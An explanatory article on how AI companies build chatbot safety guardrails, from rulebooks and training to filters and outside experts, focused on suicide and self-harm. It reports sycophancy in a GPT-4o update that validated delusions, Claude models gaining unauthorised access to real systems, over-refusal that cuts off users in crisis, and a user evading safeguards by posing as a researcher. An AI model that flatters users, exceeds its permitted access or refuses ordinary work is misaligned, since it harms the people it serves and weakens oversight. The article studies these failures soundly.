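# Safety guardrails in deployed chatbots and the use of outside experts

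## What a chatbot guardrail is, and who the outside experts are

A chatbot guardrail is any measure that limits what a deployed chatbot says or does to prevent harm. The chatbots discussed here are general-purpose services that anyone can open in a browser or on a phone, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their guardrails range from a sentence in a rulebook to an employee who reads conversations flagged by software. The companies build most of these guardrails themselves, but they also use outside experts, people or organisations they do not employ who advise on, test or grade their systems. These experts include psychiatrists, security researchers, suicide-prevention organisations and government bodies, and some outsiders test the chatbots without being invited.

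Many of the examples here concern suicide and self-harm, where the companies have described their guardrails in some detail. NPR (2026) estimated from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025 that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

### The model and the product

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation of it, piece by piece. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until the continuations resemble the answers they want. On its own, the model has no user accounts and no way to contact anybody. The product is what the company builds around the model, including the app, the sign-up page, the age rules, the memory of earlier chats, and the software that scans messages. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, add a third part, policy, meaning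 the rules and procedures for moderation. They sort remedies by the part each one changes. New training data changes the model, a better-designed helpline referral changes the product, and a new escalation procedure changes policy.

Users cannot easily tell the parts of a chatbot apart. When a conversation with Claude touches on suicide, a banner with helplines may appear, and it looks like part of the reply. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system produces it. The distinction also affects how to read test scores. Anthropic ran the suicide and self-harm tests it published in December 2025 without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation on Claude.ai. The scores therefore describe the model rather than the complete product people use.

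### One message through five layers

Companies protect users in five layers: written rules, training, filters, account controls and human review. Suppose a man spends an hour telling ChatGPT about losing his job, then types that he does not want to be here any more. He is an adult, and some weeks ago he named his sister as his Trusted Contact, an optional feature OpenAI launched in May 2026. OpenAI describes what happens next across several documents, so the exact order of the automatic steps is partly inference.

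The written rules shaped the model before he sent his message and do not screen the message itself. OpenAI's rulebook is the Model Spec, which *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) defines as a written set of rules, values and behavioural expectations for the company's models. The October 2025 version lists self-harm instructions among the harmful instructions that may require refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as is safe and omits the dangerous part (OpenAI, 2025). The people who train the model are given these rules. A second set, the usage policies, tells users what they may not do and guides the staff who review conversations.

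The model receives the man's sentence together with the hour of conversation before it. It may also receive a safety summary, a short factual note about warning signs in his earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes and that the company keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings, withhold self-harm instructions and point to help (the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom).

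Training produces a tendency, though, which can weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios, although the two tests differ in more than length. The man's hour-long conversation is the harder case. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its updates had improved safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations by 50%. That figure came from internal tests, and the company did not give the starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many failures remain.

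The third layer is filters. Most are classifiers, models that label a message, an answer, a conversation or an account, for example as showing suicide risk. They receive the man's words and the model's answer. If a classifier labels the answer as contrary to the model's safety training, OpenAI's system blocks it. If the man's words suggest distress, he may see a small "Help is available" message, which OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes as a gentle check-in. If the conversation looks serious, the system flags it and passes it on. This layer fails too. OpenAI has said that harmful answers sometimes got through, usually because the classifier underestimated their severity.

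What happens after the flag depends on the account controls, the settings and restrictions that apply to this user. Because the sister has agreed to be the man's trusted contact, ChatGPT tells him that it may notify her and suggests ways he could start a conversation with her himself. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user does not receive this notice, the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not be notified. On a teenager's account linked to a parent's, the alert would go to the parent instead. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported a failure at that step. Claude has no equivalent process for teenagers because Anthropic requires its users to be 18 or over.

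The remaining steps depend on the man having named a Trusted Contact when he was calmer. Many people will not have done so. When an NPR producer opened a new ChatGPT account in 2026, the sign-up process never mentioned the feature. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that it had "good adoption" but gave no number. If the man had named nobody, he would still have received the model's answer and the helpline message, and ChatGPT might have suggested that he set up a contact.

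In the last step, a small team of specially trained people reviews the flagged conversation and decides whether it may indicate a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company tries to do this in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the sister gets a brief message saying that suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and asking her to check in. She does not get the transcript, and she may not see the message right away. OpenAI sends nothing to crisis lines. Under the policy it stated in August 2025, it does not notify the police either, and in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement.

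### Two kinds of harm

The same written rule can cover users who want a chatbot's help to hurt other people and users who are at risk from the conversation itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, puts self-harm instructions and advice for a violent act in one category. But the two cases should be handled quite differently after the chatbot withholds the instructions.

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Refusal suits a case where a user asks for a plan to attack a colleague, because the possible victim is outside the conversation, the information itself could enable the harm, and the user loses nothing important without it. Reviewers may also ban the account, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The main difficulty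 is telling this user apart from a historian or novelist, whom OpenAI aims to answer without operational detail.

Saltz and Leibowicz collected chatbots' replies to questions such as which way of dying hurts least. One reply was essentially a sentence of refusal and the web address of a suicide-prevention association. It rightly withheld the method, but it also ended the exchange with someone who may have told nobody else. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful, and they cite clinical practice in support. Adolescents with depression and anxiety do better when a clinician personally connects them to the next source of care (a "warm handoff") than when they receive an electronic referral. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear that a call will lead to an involuntary hospital stay, so a phone number alone may not help them at all.

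A chatbot's answer can be dangerous even when the user has made no dangerous request for it to refuse. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot agreeing with a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock.

There is still a case for refusal with vulnerable users. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a short fixed reply gives the chatbot few chances to say something terrible. Companies have handled this differently. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, as of February 2026 Gemini responded to prompts it flagged as high-risk by redirecting the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT offered hotlines and "grounding" exercises, which are simple techniques for calming down. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company used advice from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory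 of helplines, so that Claude would not completely refuse to engage.

A company also cannot sort its users into people at risk and attackers and treat each group accordingly, because a person at risk may behave like an attacker. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal by claiming to be a student doing research.

### Counting the mistakes

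Any system that sorts conversations will make two sorts of error, missing people at risk and flagging people who are fine. Four measures keep these apart. Suppose that 100 conversations pass through a classifier, and that 10 of them are truly risky. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Truly risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

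Recall is the share of truly risky cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, 8 of 17, or about 47%. So a classifier can catch most risky cases and flag few harmless ones, yet most of its flags can still be wrong. Precision falls much further in ordinary use, where risky conversations are rarer.

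Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request. It differs from a false positive because a flag need not lead to a refusal. If the system blocks the answer in 3 of the 9 wrongly flagged conversations and shows a helpline banner in the other 6, it has over-refused 3 times in 90. A model can also over-refuse with no classifier involved. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests in its suicide and self-harm tests, though the company wrote the test messages itself.

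How many false positives to accept depends on what a flag triggers. Anthropic says it would rather show its banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable for a banner, which the user can dismiss, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to call the police.

The column headed "truly risky" is less reliable than it looks, because it is based on whether a human grader thought the conversation called for concern, and graders disagree. Nobody can label a conversation by its eventual outcome. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

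### Five roles for outsiders

When companies say "we worked with experts," they can mean very different arrangements, depending on who chose the experts, who paid them, and who decided what to make public. Companies tend to be least open about who paid them.

Red teamers try to make a system behave harmfully so that the company can fix the faults. The company usually recruits them. OpenAI (2024) said that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the risks of its GPT-4o model, and that company leadership makes the final decisions about deployment. It did not say what the experts earned or whether they could publish their findings. Bug bounties pay people for the faults they report. Anthropic runs such programmes through the platform HackerOne, including one for weaknesses in its classifiers. Much of what the public learns about pre-release testing comes from the system card, the company's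 own document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A clinician who grades answers judges whether a chatbot replied well to, for example, a suicidal user. Here too, the company picks the clinicians and publishes the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 mental health experts, and The Decoder reported that outside experts had reviewed over 1,800 model answers. By May 2026, OpenAI had also named a network of more than 260 licensed physicians as advisers on Trusted Contact, but it did not disclose in its announcement whether it pays them.

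An advisory council is a standing panel of outside experts whom a company consults but need not obey. OpenAI convened one, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and says it influenced Trusted Contact. The Trusted Contact announcement includes a warm quotation from one member, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, but doesn't show what the council advised against or whether OpenAI rejected any of its advice.

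An assessor with special access gets what ordinary customers do not, such as an unreleased model or internal records. Anthropic works with government bodies and private companies to test whether its models would give real help to someone building weapons. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it also planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A government body can bring public money and its own agenda, but it needs the company's cooperation to get access unless a law compels the company to provide it. What either side may publish depends on the terms they agree.

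Independent testers don't need the company's permission. They use the product as any customer would, choose their own questions and publish what they like. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. NPR's attempt to find Trusted Contact was a small test of the same type. Because independent testers see only how the product behaves, they can observe that no alert arrived, but not whether a classifier missed the message or a reviewer dismissed it. They may also have ties to the companies they test. OpenAI, for example, listed Common Sense Media among its child-safety collaborators in 2024. A test is independent if the company controls neither its design nor its publication, so who paid for it has to be established separately.

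## Writing the rules and training the model to follow them

Someone has to decide what counts as a bad answer before a filter can catch one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general principles in rulebooks and keep much of the finer detail private. Training then teaches the model to follow the rules, but imperfectly. A failure can start at either stage, and there was a well-documented case of each in 2025. Meta had written rules that allowed its chatbots to do things almost nobody would defend, and OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT whose training had made it less likely to follow a rule the company had already published.

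### What the rulebooks fix and what they leave open

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is a ranking of instructions that the company calls the chain of command. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Where the instruction mainly comes from | Who can override it |
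|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI only |
| Developer | A company that builds its own product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person in the chat | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm to people and breaking the law. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The system level lets OpenAI vary its rules by product or by the user's age. Guidelines can be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. Web pages the model reads, text the user quotes and the model's own earlier replies have no authority.

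OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) groups the top two levels as hard rules and contrasts them with defaults. A hard rule prohibits helping a user make a bomb, but a user can ask the chatbot to roast him because his request overrides the default against abuse. Some defaults are harder to override than others. The model may infer a preferred tone from context, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that the user knows about the change.

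The ranking has changed. The blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that some rules were originally outside the chain of command, and that the February 2025 rewrite moved them inside it, which let whoever held the top level change the others. The October 2025 version narrows that power because no message in a conversation, even one from OpenAI, can override a root rule, though the company can still rewrite the document.

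Hard rules work best when the danger lies in a piece of information, such as a suicide method. Most of what OpenAI made explicit in October 2025 does not concern information of this kind. The model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. Deciding whether a remark is an indirect signal takes judgement, and no ranking of authority can settle it. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to weigh and gives short pairs of sample answers, usually one compliant and one in violation. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the violating one starts with ethical questions the user must address first.

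OpenAI argues that an instruction to be helpful and safe is not enough, even for a capable model, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. With such a short rule, it says, the model would set the boundaries and people would have nothing specific to debate. That is a good argument for a public text, but the Spec is not necessarily an accurate description of ChatGPT. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models do not yet fully follow it.

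The rules for teenagers are stricter and have become more specific. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, with four commitments: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships, to avoid treating teenagers as adults or condescending to them, and to set clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an updated section that goes beyond blocking romantic or sexualised roleplay. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Testers can check for romantic language far more easily than for condescension. However, Common Sense Media's findings already cast doubt on how well the teen version protects its users.

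Anthropic's Usage Policy defines how people should and shouldn't use Claude. It covers areas such as child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, and gives more detailed guidance for industries like healthcare and finance. A separate constitution describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic says its staff develop the Usage Policy by considering five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy), along with the likelihood and scale of misuse. The company describes this approach as a lens and not a formal grading system, so much depends on the judgement of the people using it.

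Anthropic also has outside specialists stress-test its policies with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 United States election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner directing users to authoritative voting information, because following a rule more carefully would not give the model newer information.

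### Meta's rules for its own chatbots

A rulebook can also be wrong. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) disclosed an internal document from Meta, the owner of Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages, and staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the document.

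The standards permitted a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. One sample line marked as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also banned hate speech, but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also produce a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added a disclaimer.

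Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. The company removed those passages after Reuters sent it questions. Stone conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to provide the updated document. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter to Meta that the company had used the guidelines internally and had not changed them until Reuters exposed them.

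If Meta's general policy prohibited sexualising children, as Stone said, then the worked examples contradicted it, and the people training the chatbots had those examples in front of them. A model trained to follow these standards more faithfully would have behaved worse. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a company writing such standards is deciding what its own system will produce, which is different from deciding what users may post.

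Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are among the best descriptions of how to expect such systems to behave. He wanted AI companies to be more open about these decisions. OpenAI is more open, at least with its Model Spec, where somebody would quickly notice a sentence like Meta's. But OpenAI also says the public version may not include every detail, and outsiders have to trust its claim that this version is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends.

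### From a taxonomy to a graded answer

OpenAI's equivalent of Meta's worked examples is a taxonomy, a written guide that sorts sensitive conversations into types and describes the wanted and unwanted answers for each. In October 2025, OpenAI described a five-step process for creating and using these guides.

1. **Define the problem.** Staff map out the different types of potential harm.
2. **Begin to measure it.** They use tests, data from real conversations and user research to find out where and how the risks arise.
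3. **Validate the approach.** Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. **Mitigate the risks.** OpenAI trains the model further and changes the product, for example by moving sensitive conversations to a safer model.
5. **Continue measuring.** Staff check whether the changes helped and repeat the work where they did not.

A company is unlikely to measure a harm it has not defined. Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance on the chatbot or other mental health emergencies. That month, the company said it would add both to the tests for future models.

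OpenAI's emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of other relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In one published example, a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model should respond by encouraging real-world connection. In the sample answer, the chatbot thanks him, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Clinicians write some of OpenAI's ideal answers, which can then be used as training material.

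To score thousands of other answers, graders need more explicit criteria. OpenAI says it rates answers on multiple safety conditions. Its announcement did not list them, but for this conversation they might include whether the answer points the user towards other people and avoids presenting the chatbot as a substitute for them. Graders could still reasonably disagree about the sample answer. The chatbot says it is really glad he enjoys talking to it, and ends with a question that invites him to carry on. That may be ordinary warmth, or it may slightly feed his attachment. If he were 15, saying it is "really glad" might also break the August 2026 rule against implying that ChatGPT has feelings.

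For each of three areas, OpenAI reported a compliance rate, which is the share of answers that met its own taxonomies. Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Area | Previous GPT-5 model | Updated GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The model started from a much higher score on suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI already had long-standing tests, and improved most in an area without them. This suggests that writing a taxonomy and training on it does change behaviour. However, OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations likely to produce bad answers, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer. The company claimed a 65–80% drop in inadequate answers in live conversations. Because OpenAI uses the taxonomies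 both to teach the model and to track its performance, outsiders can infer from a high score that the model has learned OpenAI's standard, but not that the standard is right.

### How training puts the rules into the model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the company uses reward signals to rate them, then updates the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write the kind of answer that earned high ratings, without needing to look up a rule.

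The methods differ mainly in what produces the ratings. In human preference training, people compare or score answers. The company typically then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings and can rate far more answers than people could read. Human ratings capture qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as tact, but also human weaknesses, such as liking answers that agree with them. Anthropic combines preferences from real people with data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should do in sensitive conversations.

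Companies can also produce a reward from written criteria. A grader, usually another model, scores each answer by how many of the criteria it meets. When choosing reward signals, OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. A company can revise written criteria without first collecting thousands of new human judgements. But the model learns only what the grader rewards. It might learn to offer a hotline whenever the word "suicide" appears, which would score well on many training examples but fail the man who says only that he does not want to be here any more. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec partly because a model can give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, and then behave differently in a new situation.

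Deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the model to reason about the policy text before it answers. Some of OpenAI's models reason in a hidden chain of thought, which is text that the user sees only as a summary, if at all. A model that considers why a rule exists is more likely to handle correctly a case its trainers did not anticipate. In March 2026, OpenAI said that such techniques help but are not a complete solution.

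Safe-completion training teaches a model to consider what its answer would make possible. A model trained mainly to judge the request must decide whether to comply or refuse, so it has to guess what the user intends. For example, a parent tidying a cupboard and a person at risk might use identical words to ask which household medicines are dangerous in an overdose. A model trained on safe completions can tell either of them how to store medicines safely and whom to call after an accidental poisoning, while leaving out the doses.

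This should reduce over-refusal, since the parent still gets a useful answer, but OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate when it described the approach in May 2026. It did report that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without safety summaries, the notes about warning signs in earlier chats. This suggests that the notes don't make ordinary answers worse, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT refuses harmless requests.

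Anthropic's results are more direct. On benign requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same very low refusal rate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused none. All four responded appropriately to more than 97% of single messages with clear risk. On these synthetic tests, then, the models were cautious about dangerous requests and still rarely refused harmless ones. Ambiguous cases, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress, are harder, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for them.

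Two projects test more broadly whether models follow their makers' rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reported that newer models comply more often, though it attributed a small part of the difference to judging old models by recent rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models against three published specifications, using a judge model to grade each answer against a statement in the specification. In the main analysis, the judge is a model from the same developer as the model being graded. This makes a failing grade hard for the developer to dismiss as bias against it, but a passing grade is weaker evidence because the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it grades.

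### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had weighted the reward signals badly in training, and users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Avoiding sycophancy was already part of the Model Spec, so the problem was not a gap in the written rules.

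OpenAI had changed several things at once to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

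Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose one signal scores how well an answer follows the company's rules and another scores how much users like it, each from 0 to 1. A frank answer gets 0.9 for the rules and 0.4 for liking, and a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the rules count for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60, even though the rules and both answers' scores for following them are unchanged.

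OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. It ran automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, safety tests that concentrated on malicious users, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test could not make up for this because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, which favoured the same agreeableness that the thumbs-up signal had encouraged in training.

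OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the subjective doubts of a few experts against the approval of the users who had tried the model. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision. These testers were employees, so OpenAI was not ignoring outside advice, but outside experts who report a vague concern are likely to face the same problem, because a launch team can easily discount a concern without a measurement to support it.

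By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to the testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce known limitations with each update.

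A company that tests its chatbot for sycophancy must still decide how agreeable the chatbot should be. Anthropic, which has tested for sycophancy since 2022, has one Claude model act out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grade the results. On this test, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic gave the models older conversations to continue, some of which may already have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. These low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not specifically chosen conversations that contained a bad answer. Anthropic explained the difference between the models by saying that it had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency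 in Opus.

### Why long conversations weaken the training

Under the Model Spec, the model's own earlier replies have no authority, so fifty friendly messages should not loosen a rule, but in practice they can. A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, including what it has already written, and tends to continue in the same manner. If it has agreed with a user for an hour, it tends to keep agreeing. Anthropic compares changing direction at that point to steering a ship that is already moving.

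A long conversation can also exceed the amount of text the model can process. ChatGPT then drops part of the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model still has access to. The missing text could include an early remark about wanting to die. Even when the model has the whole conversation, the risk may be spread over several messages that each look harmless. Training examples can't cover every route such a conversation might take.

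Anthropic has tested the problem in two ways. Its multi-turn test runs a conversation over several exchanges and checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. The other test starts from real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly, and the newer model has to take over in the middle. These are the shares of appropriate responses that Anthropic published in December 2025:

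| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Taking over an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, but Opus 4.1 handled little more than half of the longer scenarios appropriately. A company that published only the single-message scores could present Opus 4.1 as nearly as safe as its successor, so those scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot treats someone who talks to it for an hour. The table's columns do measure slightly different things. Opus 4.5 did better when it took over a troubled conversation than in the ordinary multi-turn test, probably because the multi-turn test penalises a wider range of faults, including being too pushy with helplines.

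OpenAI's figures look better but are harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This does not show that ChatGPT was safer than Claude, because each company wrote its own scenarios and set its own standards. The comparison OpenAI illustrated also involved users asking for suicide or self-harm instructions, and withholding those is a narrower task than responding well to a distressed person throughout a conversation.

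The updates OpenAI announced in May 2026 focused on risk that emerges gradually. Besides the 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company reported a 16% improvement where the user might harm someone else. It also tested risk spread across separate chats, where a new conversation would normally look harmless because the warning signs were in an old one. In these tests, the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

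Those gains across chats depend on the safety summaries, which can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The average doesn't show whether the errors were trivial or whether a few summaries were badly mistaken, for instance by recording a user's worry about a friend as the user's own plan. Such a mistake would make the model needlessly cautious with that user in a later conversation, where nothing he had typed would explain why.

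## Filters that check messages and answers

Training doesn't prevent every bad answer, and a company can't retrain its main model every time someone finds another, so it also runs filters that check messages and answers. The filters make mistakes too, and when dangerous content is rare, most of what they flag can be harmless.

### What a filter reads

An input filter reads the user's message before the model replies. If it blocks the message, the model doesn't generate a reply. But the filter has to decide before there is a reply, so it can't tell whether a question about household medicines will lead to storage advice or a list of doses.

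The filter may also read text the user did not type. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that the filters on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models check files, web search results, saved memory and material from connected apps. A student who uploads a toxicology paper could therefore set off a filter even if their question is harmless.

An output filter checks the chatbot's answer. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the end would either act too late or delay the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter Anthropic built that works while the answer is being written. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops.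 The user can already see any text displayed before then, so the filter has to react early. During testing, a programming error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

An exchange filter reads the answer together with the question. "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about flour or poison, and a filter that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Anthropic's separate input and output filters with a single exchange filter. This filter checks the user's message, then rechecks the conversation as the model writes each batch of tokens.

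Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find possible cyberattacks, for example, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs that something is wrong with the account.

### What happens when a filter fires

The simplest response is to block the answer. Anthropic does this when a user tries to extract Claude's internal reasoning, for instance by asking the model to repeat it word for word.

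A company can also change what the model writes. Anthropic calls its version "response steering". When a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, the system adds instructions to Claude's system prompt that lead the model to write a different answer.

Companies can also switch models. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, which should help a distressed user get a better answer. Anthropic moves some biology requests to a less capable model, which would be less useful to someone making a weapon. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back, and the filter may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another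 model.

A false positive inconveniences the user less when another model still answers. That made it easier for Anthropic to launch its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model's launch by weeks or months.

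At first, Anthropic also limited some of Fable 5's answers about developing advanced language models and did not tell users when it did so. Willison described a "huge outcry" over this policy, which the company had disclosed in the system card. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to another model. The visible switch is much better, even for people who dislike the restriction. With a hidden limit, a user would mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best, and an independent tester would record it as a lack of ability.

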